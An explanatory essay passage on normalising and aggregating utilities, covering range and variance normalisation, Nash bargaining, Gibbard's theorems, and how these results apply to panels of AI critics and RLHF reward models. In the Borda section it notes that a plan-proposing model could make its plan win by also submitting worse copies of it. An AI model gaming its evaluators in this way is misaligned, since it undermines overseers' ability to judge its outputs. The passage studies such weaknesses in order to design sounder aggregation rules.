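Total surplus is higher with one price. The utilities in the last two rows run from 0, when the price is so high that nobody in the group buys, to 1, when the price equals the cost of production, which is zero in this example. If there are as many students as adults, the procedure ranks separate prices higher, because students lose more on this scale from a single price than adults gain. If fewer than about 29% of the buyers are students, it ranks one price higher.

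## How can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Normalisation sets the zero and unit of each person's utility scale so that we can add different people's utilities. Peitler and Schlag's scales from 0 to 1 are an example. The rule calculates each person's unit from that person's preferences, so nobody has to judge whether Ann really gains more than Bob. There are several such rules, and they often lead to different conclusions about what society should choose.

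### Range normalisation

Suppose that Ann's VNM utilities for three options x, y and z are 10, 0 and 0, while Bob's are 0, 8 and 10. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, by replacing each utility u with

(u − worst) / (best − worst).

Ann's utilities become 1, 0 and 0, and Bob's become 0, 0.8 and 1. The sums are 1.0 for x, 0.8 for y and 1.0 for z. Economists call this way of ranking options relative utilitarianism. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow in 1951 credited the idea of the 0 to 1 scale to Abraham Kaplan, who had apparently told him about it.

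Under relative utilitarianism, raising Bob's chance of getting his best option instead of his worst by one percentage point is as valuable as doing the same for Ann. Doubling all of Bob's original utilities doesn't change the result, so the rule satisfies Sen's invariance condition for utilities that we can't compare. It also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so by Sen's theorem it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

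Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept this violation as the price of comparing people by their preferences. Evidence that Ann's preference for x over y is strong can only come from how she compares x and y with other options. They therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by dropping the requirement that social preferences ignore intensity, and prove that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the result. They keep strong Pareto, anonymity and the VNM axioms for society, and add three conditions:

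- Independence of redundant alternatives: if everyone finds an option exactly as good as the same lottery over the remaining options, it is redundant. Preferences about redundant options don't affect the social ranking of the rest.
- Consistency: suppose x is socially at least as good as y when Ann is indifferent between all options. Then it still is if she acquires other preferences but remains indifferent between x and y.
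- A technical continuity condition.

The continuity condition has to be weak, because under relative utilitarianism a small change in people's utilities can abruptly change society's preferences. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives an example in which three options have utilities of 1, 0.5 + ε and 0 for one person, and 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1 for another. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. Society prefers the middle option for every positive ε, however small, but is indifferent between all three when ε is 0.

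Börgers and Choo simplify the axioms by asking what a planner's choices reveal. Suppose a planner is indifferent to a change that raises Ann's chance of her best option by two percentage points and lowers Bob's chance of his by one, in each case at the expense or to the benefit of the person's worst option. If nobody else is affected, the planner gives Ann's normalised utility half the weight of Bob's. Harsanyi's premises allow this exchange rate to depend on the whole profile. Börgers and Choo restrict it with three axioms:

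- Separability: the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. Society can't give Ann extra weight because her tastes are unusual.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. With enough variety in the possible preferences, this means society can't give Bob less weight for having bad taste.
- Anonymity: society treats everyone alike, which makes all the weights equal.

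Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They don't find this unreasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. They offer the axioms to describe how a planner might choose, not to argue that anyone should choose this way.

Karni and Weymark (2024) need only one profile in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They define the strength of Ann's preference for p over q as the difference between her normalised utilities for them. They add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises, under which p and q are equally good socially if Ann prefers p to q, Bob prefers q to p equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent.

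By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum of the normalised utilities. Let a be Ann's weight and b Bob's, and suppose Ann gains 0.1 from a change and Bob loses 0.1. The axiom requires society to be indifferent to the change, so 0.1a − 0.1b = 0 and the weights are equal. Lotteries with equal and opposite effects on two people always exist if each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. We can reduce the larger of two such private gains to the size of the smaller by making it less likely, and then combine the two choices so that one person gains what the other loses.

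The theorem depends mostly on how strength is defined. Karni and Weymark consider why we should measure it by differences in normalised utility rather than, say, by the square roots of those differences for one person and the cubes for another. One of their answers is that if Ann's gain offsets Bob's loss, half the chance of the gain should offset half the chance of the loss. They admit that their arguments for the measure are contentious, and they don't claim that their theorem is a compelling reason to use relative utilitarianism for collective decisions.

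### What happens when we add an option?

Suppose a fourth option, w, becomes available, worth 20 to Ann and 0 to Bob on their original scales. Ann's best option is now w, so her normalised utility for x falls from 1 to 0.5. Bob's scale doesn't change. Society used to rank x above y by 1.0 to 0.8. Now x scores 0.5 and y still scores 0.8, so the ranking reverses even though neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about x or y.

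Karni and Weymark call such reversals arguably unsatisfactory and compare them to those of the Borda rule, the points system in Arrow's example. A defender could reply that until w appeared, x was the best thing that could happen to Ann, and now we know that something twice as good is possible. But it is hard to see why this should make Ann's interest in x less important if society was never going to choose w.

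We could avoid some reversals by normalising over more than the options at hand, as Peitler and Schlag's second procedure does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call a rule narrow if it normalises within each decision and broad if it normalises over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by their prior probabilities. They prefer broad rules, partly because narrow ones lead to cycles. Under a narrow rule, when there are only two options, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so adding up the scores is the same as a majority vote. The three voters who disagreed about disarmament, cold war and hot war therefore produce the same cycle as before.

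A broad rule prevents this by using one scale for every decision. But somebody then has to judge which decisions might arise and how likely they are, and these judgements affect everyone's weight. Including w in the list of possible options halves Ann's score for x, even if nobody ever offers w.

### Variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mainly discuss a different problem with the same mathematics, in which moral theories take the place of people. Suppose you aren't sure whether average or total utilitarianism is true, and you can quadruple the population by halving average well-being. Doing so is wrong if average utilitarianism is true, and not doing so is wrong if total utilitarianism is true. To weigh the two theories, you have to know which mistake would be worse. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same range.

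Other rules look just as fair as range normalisation. Sen made this point in 1970 with a rule that gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and makes that person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli similarly asked why we should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than the mean and maximum.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors instead favour equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. This means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Ann's utilities of 10, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 4.71, so x is worth 10/4.71, or 2.12, to her. Bob's have a standard deviation of 4.32. The following table gives the total scores of the three original options under each rule.

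| What the rule equalises | x | y | z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | x and z tie |
| Variance | 2.12 | 1.85 | 2.31 | z |
| Sum of utilities above the worst (Sen) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | x |
| Distance from mean to best (Sepielli) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | z |

All four rules apply the same formula to Ann and Bob, so that kind of equal treatment isn't enough to choose between them. The argument for variance normalisation is that it most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors make this idea precise in two ways. The first leads to variance normalisation, range normalisation or a rule that equalises the average distance from the median, depending on the further assumptions. The second leads to variance normalisation or a rule that equalises the average gap between two options, again depending on the assumptions.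 Only variance normalisation appears both times, and they think it follows from the most natural assumptions in each case, so they tentatively favour it.

With two people, variance normalisation gives them equal say in one sense, because society's utilities are equally correlated with each person's. We can picture each person's utilities, measured from their mean, as an arrow with one coordinate for each option. Variance normalisation makes the two arrows equally long, so their sum points exactly midway between them. In the example, society's utilities have a correlation of 0.09 with both Ann's and Bob's, which is low because Ann and Bob disagree about almost everything. With range normalisation, the correlations are 0.50 with Ann's and −0.33 with Bob's. The argument doesn't extend to larger groups, where society's utilities will be more correlated with those of people whose preferences resemble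 many others'.

Variance normalisation doesn't prevent the reversal either. With w on the list, x scores 1.21 and y scores 1.76. Variance normalisation is also sensitive to options that don't affect range normalisation. Suppose that instead of w we add an option v, worth 5 to Ann and 0 to Bob. Ann prefers x to v and Bob is indifferent, so there is no reason to choose v. Since v lies within both people's ranges, the range scores of x, y and z stay the same. But v makes Ann's utilities less spread out and Bob's more spread out. The variance score of x rises from 2.12 to 2.41 and that of z falls from 2.31 to 2.20, so x replaces z as the best option, and anyone who controls the list can change the result by adding such an option.

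### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

We can also avoid the need for a common unit by multiplying utilities. The mathematician John Nash proposed this in 1950 as a solution for two people who bargain. We fix a baseline, such as what happens if they fail to agree, and rank options by

(Ann's utility − her baseline) × (Bob's utility − his baseline).

Suppose one option gives Ann a gain of 9 and Bob a gain of 2 over the baseline, while another gives them gains of 5 and 4. The product rule multiplies the gains, so it ranks the second option higher, by 20 to 18. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes the products to 200 and 180 but keeps their order. By contrast, rescaling one person's utilities can reverse the order of the sums. Adding a constant to Bob's utilities doesn't change the products, because it raises his baseline by the same amount.

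The rule needs a meaningful zero for each person, which the baseline provides, but it doesn't need a common unit. As long as the baseline stays the same, adding an option like w can't change the order of the others. The social ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences among lotteries over those two and the baseline, so the rule comes much closer to satisfying Arrow's independence condition than range normalisation does.

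It does so by giving up one of Harsanyi's premises, the independence axiom for social preferences. Suppose one option gives Ann and Bob gains of 4 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 4. The product of the gains is 4 in both cases. A fair coin toss between the two options gives each person an expected gain of 2.5, for a product of 6.25. Society therefore prefers the toss to either option, although independence requires it to be indifferent. People who agree with Diamond about lotteries may welcome this. Averaging the products of the outcomes instead would satisfy independence but, as we saw earlier, violate the ex ante Pareto principle.

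*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online article about comparing moral theories, classifies Nash's solution as a collective normalisation, in which each person's unit depends on everyone's preferences. Suppose Ann's favourite option gives her a gain of 10 and Bob nothing, while Bob's favourite gives him a gain of 2 and Ann nothing. Among lotteries between the two, a fair coin toss maximises the product of their expected gains, which are 5 for Ann and 1 for Bob. If we divide Ann's utilities by 5 and Bob's by 1, the toss also maximises their sum, but so does every other lottery between the two options.

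The choice of baseline can decide which option is best. In the first example, suppose Ann could gain 4 without an agreement. Her remaining gains are then 5 and 1, so the products are 10 and 4, and the first option is better. We expect a better alternative to agreement to improve Ann's position in bargaining, but this is harder to defend as a principle of justice. We also have to exclude options that leave people below the baseline, because two losses would multiply to a positive number. To avoid this problem, the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed in 1979 that the baseline should be worse for everyone than any option society might consider.

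### Do equal ranges mean equal stakes?

Suppose a council has to choose between two routes for a road. One would slightly spoil the view from Ann's and Carol's houses, and the other would demolish Bob's house. Under range normalisation, each person's preferred route gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the route that demolishes Bob's house has the higher total, 2 to 1. Variance normalisation gives the same result.

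The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the unfairness of range normalisation part of a larger argument in 1995. His target was the view that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out his argument in three steps:

- The only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences is to set everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0.
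- This way of comparing them is unfair.
- If a theory of well-being doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

Weintraub thinks Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if correct, would also count against other plausible theories of well-being. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also reject the first step, because variance normalisation too uses only people's preferences. But having another rule doesn't answer the charge of unfairness.

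We can fix the road example by including more options. If Ann's scale also covers losing her own house, a slightly worse view will make only a small difference on it. But a deeper version of the objection remains, because the gap between Bob's best and worst possible lives may be much larger than Ann's even if they have the same preferences among lotteries.

Karni and Weymark reply that society should ignore differences in people's capacity for satisfaction. Like Robbins, they treat equal capacity as an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. They find it implausible that everyone's range-normalised utility would match an objective measure of welfare, if one existed. But they think a rule based on such a measure might be unattractive, because people with a greater capacity for well-being would count for more.

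Another defence is available to a utilitarian who does care about those differences but knows nothing about them. Let rᵢ be the unknown difference in welfare between person i's worst and best options, and suppose welfare rises in proportion to normalised utility. If our evidence gives us the same expected value r for everyone, then

expected total welfare = r × (sum of normalised utilities) + a constant.

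Relative utilitarianism then selects the option with the highest expected total. This argument supports equal ranges only when we have no information about who has more at stake, so it doesn't apply to the council, which knows that losing a house is worse than losing part of a view.

Ignorance about people's capacities gives us a reason to treat them alike, but we still have to decide which property of their utilities to equalise. The same argument supports variance normalisation if we expect everyone's welfare to have the same standard deviation rather than the same range. We can't expect both in the example with x, y and z, because a standard deviation is 47% of the range for Ann but only 43% for Bob. If we expect their ranges to be equal, we must expect Ann's welfare to have the larger standard deviation.

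### Exaggerating scores

So far we have assumed that society knows everyone's utilities. If it has to ask for them, people may have a reason to misreport. Suppose three people have the following normalised utilities, and society chooses the option with the highest total.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

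If everyone is honest, society chooses y. But if Bob reports 0 for y instead of 0.7, y's total falls to 1.6 and society chooses z, his favourite. Ann likes z least, so she may respond by reporting 1 for y instead of 0.6. This raises y's total to 2.0, and y wins again. If everyone reasons this way, the scores move towards 0 and 1 and no longer show how strongly people prefer one option to another.

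Normalisation stops Bob from gaining influence by multiplying all his scores by 1,000, but not from misrepresenting the gaps between options. Variance normalisation limits this, because he can exaggerate one gap only by reducing others. If he expects a close contest between y and z, his best strategy is to report them as far apart as possible and put x halfway between them, even though he likes x least.

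People can also misreport their preferences about options that society won't choose. Suppose w is unavailable but is still used to set Ann's scale. Her honest report that w is twice as good as x halves her influence on the choice between x and y. She does better by saying that w is no better than x, which restores the score of x to 1.0.

### Gibbard's theorems

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem isn't limited to methods that add up scores. His theorem covers every procedure in which each person submits a ballot, which can be a ranking, a list of scores or anything else, and the ballots determine a single option without any use of chance. If at least three options can win, and each person always has a ballot that is best for her whatever the others submit, then the procedure is dictatorial, meaning that one person can always secure any of the possible results.

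Cardinal ballots don't help, because the procedure chooses a single option without using chance. Once the other ballots are fixed, Bob's best ballot is one that produces the result he ranks highest among those he can bring about, however much he prefers it to the others. By the theorem, no rule with three or more possible winners and no dictator can always give everyone a ballot that is best for them whatever the others report. The theorem doesn't show how often people can gain by exaggerating, and Bob needed some idea of what Ann and Carol would report to do so.

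Strength of preference does matter if the result can be a lottery, so we might hope to do better by using chance. In 1977, Gibbard studied procedures that turn rankings into lotteries and never give anyone a reason to misreport. He proved that each is a random mixture of rules, each of which either lets one person's ballot determine the result or allows only two options to win. With three or more options, if we also require that an option never wins when everyone prefers some other option, only random dictatorship remains. It picks a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and chooses her favourite option.

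Hylland extended this result to cardinal ballots in 1980. Even when people report their full VNM utilities, random dictatorship is the only procedure under which nobody can gain by misreporting, provided that there are at least three options and that an option wins for certain if it is everyone's favourite.

Picking a person at random and adopting their first choice gives people no reason to exaggerate, because the rest of each ballot is ignored. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, if each person is equally likely to be picked, x, y and z each have a one-in-three chance. Ann's expected utility is then 0.53, and Bob's and Carol's are 0.57. All three would prefer choosing y for certain, which would give Ann 0.6, Bob 0.7 and Carol 1.

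## Do the impossibility results apply to a panel of AI critics?

When several AI models judge the same work, engineers face a problem similar to that of combining people's preferences. In *The Open Agency Model*, the researcher Eric Drexler argues that complex tasks can be done without a single powerful AI agent that plans and acts on its own. Some models could propose plans, diverse AI critics could help choose between them, and other systems could carry out the chosen plan step by step.

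Developers already use AI critics on a smaller scale. Usually, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a developer gives a language model a list of criteria and has it grade another model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends panels of such judges, drawn from different model families, that decide by majority vote. It treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems in which several models work on a problem together decide by majority vote, by consensus or by a single judge's decision.

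A search of the literature found no theorem specifically about AI critics. Writers on the subject apply results about voters instead. This is mathematically valid because Arrow's proof uses only the rankings, regardless of who or what produced them. But Arrow meant his conditions to be reasonable demands on a society, and they may not be reasonable for a panel.

### What do the critics disagree about?

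It helps to distinguish three kinds of panel:

- Value panel: each critic speaks for the values of a different person or group.
- Criteria panel: each critic measures something different, such as safety, cost or usefulness.
- Estimation panel: all the critics try to answer the same factual question, such as whether a proof is valid, and each sometimes gets it wrong.

The theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi apply to a value panel much as they apply to the people it represents, and they also bear on a criteria panel. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out that voters in social choice theory need not be human in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Philosophers of science have treated virtues such as simplicity and accuracy as voters that rank scientific theories, and ethical principles could rank an AI system's answers in the same way.

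On an estimation panel, there is a right answer, so we can judge a rule by how often it finds it. Suppose three critics each judge a proof correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger groups. If all members have the same probability, above one half, of being right, and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

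Arrow's conditions lose much of their appeal for a panel of AI critics. If one critic is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 82% of the time. The best rule is therefore a dictatorship, in which the most accurate critic decides alone. Independence of irrelevant alternatives can also exclude useful information. Suppose we slip a proof that we know to be invalid into the list, and one critic ranks it first. We should then trust that critic less about the other proofs, but a rule that satisfies independence can't use this information to rank them.

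Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for human feedback in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They think statistical estimation suits people who make noisy guesses at one truth, while axioms like Arrow's suit people whose values differ. A real panel may have both kinds of disagreement. Two critics may disagree about a plan because one cares more about safety or because one has misread the plan, and averaging their scores treats both disagreements alike.

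### When can a majority rank options consistently?

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study a criteria panel in which performance measures are the voters and language models are the options. One example comes from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three measures rank three models as follows.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
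|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

These rankings have the same pattern as the three voters' rankings of disarmament, cold war and hot war, so the majority preferences again form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks, as in the Borda rule, avoids cycles, but they found that adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

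These measures are already cardinal, since accuracy is a percentage and time is in seconds. But we can't add them until someone decides how many seconds a percentage point is worth. This is easier to decide for a criteria panel than for Ann and Bob, because the designer can set the exchange rate according to what the system is for, and checking it doesn't require comparing two people's experiences.

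A designer may also be willing to break one of Arrow's other conditions. Suppose a panel always follows its safety critic when that critic prefers one plan to another, and uses a second critic only to break ties. The safety critic is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, and the rule meets all his other conditions. Giving one critic such power isn't unfair to the others, because a criterion has no claim to an equal say. But the panel would give up any amount of usefulness for the slightest gain in safety.

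Gordienko and colleagues instead relax unrestricted domain. Performance measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings, because they are related in systematic ways. The paper considers three patterns under which majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions:

- Single-peaked: we can arrange the models in a line so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
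- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every measure ranks one of the groups entirely above the other, though not necessarily the same one.
- Distance-restricted: any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The results for the first two patterns require an odd number of measures, and the economist Duncan Black proved the one for single-peaked rankings in 1948. When the measures' favourite models are marked on the line, the middle favourite beats every other model. It beats any model to its left because the middle measure and all those with favourites further right rank it higher, and the same argument in reverse applies to models on its right.

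On HELM MMLU, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for 94% of the combinations of models, measures and subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings. At least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 choices of models and measures. Consistency depended heavily on the measures. The majority ranking was always consistent when all three measured accuracy, and 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

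The three accuracy measures are so similar that counting them separately is almost like giving one critic three votes. Majority voting therefore works most reliably when the critics have least to disagree about, whereas Drexler's proposal depends on diverse critics. Majority voting also ignores how much better one option is than another on each criterion, so it can produce a consistent result that isn't sensible.

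But a panel that only has to choose a plan doesn't need a complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Only four satisfied one of the three patterns, but the majority ranking was consistent on 40, and on another 21 one model beat all the others. When no model does, they suggest finding the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing within that group by whatever matters most. This narrowed the list on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

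### Do critics satisfy Harsanyi's premises?

Harsanyi's theorem seems to offer a designer more than Arrow's, since it shows how to combine the critics' scores. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses the theorem to argue that someone who cares about both the accuracy and the fairness of a prediction algorithm, and who accepts a suitable Pareto condition, should judge the algorithm by a weighted sum of utilities for the two. We have to check each premise before applying this argument to a panel.

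The first is that each critic's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites studies finding that language models often have cyclic preferences when they compare two items at a time. Cycles are more common with weaker judges and, in one study, when the items are close in quality. We can prevent cycles by having the critic score each plan separately, but the scores may still not be VNM utilities. Suppose a critic scores success at 10 and failure at 2. If the scores are VNM utilities, a plan with an even chance of each must score 6. If the critic gives it 3, either its preferences violate the axioms or its scores aren't on the right scale. We would have to ask the critic about other lotteries to find out which.

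This step is easy to miss. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify training language models on the sum of their users' utilities, but acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, not for lotteries.

The second premise, that the panel's own ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, depends partly on the designer's choices. The ranking automatically satisfies the axioms if the panel maximises an expected score, but it may not if the panel decides by majority vote.

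*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the critics must also agree about probabilities. Two critics may want the same outcomes but expect different results from a plan. A designer could meet this requirement by having one model forecast the results and asking the critics only how good those results would be. Any mistakes in the forecast would then affect every critic's judgment.

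The Pareto condition is the hardest premise to justify. On a value panel, following it is a way to respect the people the critics represent, if the critics represent them accurately. On a criteria panel, it is reasonable only if the list of criteria is complete. Suppose the critics score only safety, cost and usefulness, and two plans get the same scores, but one involves breaking a promise. Pareto indifference requires the panel to rank the two plans equally.

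On an estimation panel, agreement between critics is only evidence that they are right. Suppose one plan in ten has a hidden flaw, and each of three critics misses a flaw 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If they miss flaws independently, a plan that all three approve has a 0.09% chance of being flawed. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance is 2.2%, the same as after one approval. *STRIVE* (2026) found that all 11 configurations of model judges failed on the same five items.

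Independent critics can also be unanimously wrong about what to do. Suppose a plan is worth adopting only if it is at least 90% likely to work, and that it initially has a 50% chance. Each of three critics then finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if the plan works as if it doesn't. Each concludes that the plan is 80% likely to work and votes against it. But together, the three pieces of evidence raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about a 98% chance, so the panel should adopt the plan even though every critic rejects it. Unlike Ann and Bob, who wanted their bet for incompatible reasons, these critics agree for the same reason, but each lacks the others' evidence.

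Nascimento's result for small violations of the Pareto condition doesn't help much here, because a panel that corrects for a shared blind spot may have to depart far from the critics' unanimous view.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes a formula like the weighted sum that Harsanyi derives from conditions on the combined ranking. In the paper, a user, Alice, gets advice from several AI systems whose goals differ from hers. The paper assumes that her utility is within some error of a weighted average of theirs, plus a constant. This could hold if, for example, the systems all aim at her goals but make unrelated mistakes, but if every system has the same bias, no weights will remove it.

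Finally, Harsanyi assumed a fixed group of individuals, but the designer of an AI panel chooses its members and can easily copy a critic. If every critic has equal weight, running the same model twice doubles its influence. Anonymity prevents favouritism between panel members, but not in choosing them.

### What does a score learned from comparisons mean?

Many critics compare two outputs at a time instead of scoring them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry model as the standard way to turn such comparisons into scores. It treats a critic's choices as a noisy reflection of underlying scores r(x) and r(y), and assumes that the probability of preferring x to y is

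P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Rearranging this gives

r(x) − r(y) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If the critic prefers each option half the time, the difference is 0. The more consistently it prefers x, the larger the difference.

These scores look cardinal because their differences have a meaning, but their unit depends on how noisy the critic is. Suppose one critic prefers x to y 90% of the time, which gives x a lead of ln 9, or 2.20. A second critic prefers y 60% of the time, which gives y a lead of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so x wins if we add the scores.

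Now suppose the second critic keeps the same values but has one-sixth of the noise. Its score difference becomes six times as large, or 2.43. It then prefers y 92% of the time, and y has the higher total score.

| | First critic's lead for x | Second critic's lead for y | Sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 2.20 | 0.41 | x |
| One-sixth of the noise for the second critic | 2.20 | 2.43 | y |

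Tan and colleagues discuss a similar formula for noisy choices that separates the two quantities. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the critic picks the better option. With two options, the learned difference in scores is β times the difference in utility. We can learn only this product from comparisons, so we can't tell strong preferences from consistent ones. Changing β for one critic multiplies all its scores by a positive number, which is the kind of change that Sen said carries no information when utilities aren't comparable.

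For a language model, such a change may require only a different setting. If the model answers with a single word, its operator can multiply the score difference by six by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to one sixth. If a critic always gives the same answer, the difference is infinite.

Range normalisation would remove the effect of noise and, with only x and y to choose from, produce a tie in both cases. But as in the example of the road, it would also remove any real difference in what is at stake.

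On an estimation panel, adding these scores can be right. Suppose the first critic's 90% is the probability, given its evidence, that x is the right answer, and the second critic's 60% is the probability that y is. If their evidence is independent and both answers were equally likely at first, then by Bayes' rule the combined odds are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1 in favour of x, which is the same as subtracting 0.41 from 2.20. A less noisy critic then deserves more weight because it is more likely to be right. But a critic can be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters.

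Even one critic's scale depends partly on an assumption about noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution. Suppose a critic prefers x to y 60% of the time and x to z 99% of the time. The gap between x and z is 11.3 times the gap between x and y under the Bradley–Terry model, but 9.2 times if the noise has a normal distribution. On a genuine cardinal scale, the critic's preferences alone would determine this ratio.

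### What happens if we pool the comparisons?

Developers often train a single model to score answers using everyone's comparisons, instead of learning separate scores for each critic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works this way. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use the second model's scores as rewards to train the first.

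Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this procedure ranks options by their Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof for a finite set of options and unlimited data. If the data cover all pairs equally, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its actual win rate. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it also wins more often in the data. Ranking options by win rate gives the same order as the Borda count.

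The learned scores therefore share the weaknesses of Arrow's points system. Conitzer and colleagues think one of these weaknesses matters for chatbots, whose answers are often very similar. Suppose two critics prefer plan x to plan y and a third prefers y to x. We now add two slightly worse copies of y.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics 1 and 2 | x | y | first copy | second copy |
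| Critic 3 | y | first copy | second copy | x |

With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x gets 6 points and y gets 7. The copies make y the winner, although two of the three critics still prefer x to y. A model that proposes plans could therefore help a plan win by also submitting worse versions of it.

Pooling also discards the record of who made each comparison. If half the critics always prefer x and half always prefer y, the pooled data look the same as if every critic had tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two options can't reveal which types of people gave them, and that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three options. The designer of a panel can avoid the problem by keeping each critic's comparisons separate.

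The Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences, but reward models may not, because they calculate each option's score from its features and so can't give every option whatever score fits best. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of numerical features and each voter also ranks options by such a sum. They prove that the Bradley–Terry method and a broad class of similar methods can then violate the Pareto condition.

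We can follow their construction with two features. Options a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy, and the copy of c, c′, has features (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose 60% of the voters give the features weights of 1 and 10, and 40% give them weights of −1 and 0. The first group gives c′ a score of 0.04 and the second gives it 0.01. Both give c 0, so everybody prefers c′ to c.

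The weights that best fit all the comparisons are about 0.27 and 0. With these weights, c′ has a score of about −0.003, so it ranks below c. Because c and c′ are so similar, getting their order wrong hardly affects the overall fit, and the comparisons between a, b and c largely determine the weights.

In the same example, the learned ranking also differs from the majority's, even though some choice of weights would reproduce the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues design another rule, based on how many others each option beats by majority, that satisfies both the Pareto condition and this majority condition. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry method can satisfy both conditions too. However, neither method puts different critics' strengths of preference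 on one scale.

### Arguments about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. People cite Arrow's theorem when they ask whose values those should be. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from it that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model by RLHF while treating everyone equally. Strictly, the theorem is that every rule breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Many rules treat everyone equally, and they can give different results, as Conitzer and colleagues show in an example with 23 voters.

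| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in a cycle, here the one for A over B, and picks B. Mishra wants developers to disclose which rule they use. Conitzer and colleagues see the variety as a reason to study the rules. They think the main lesson of Arrow's theorem is that, when we have only rankings, we must weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives.

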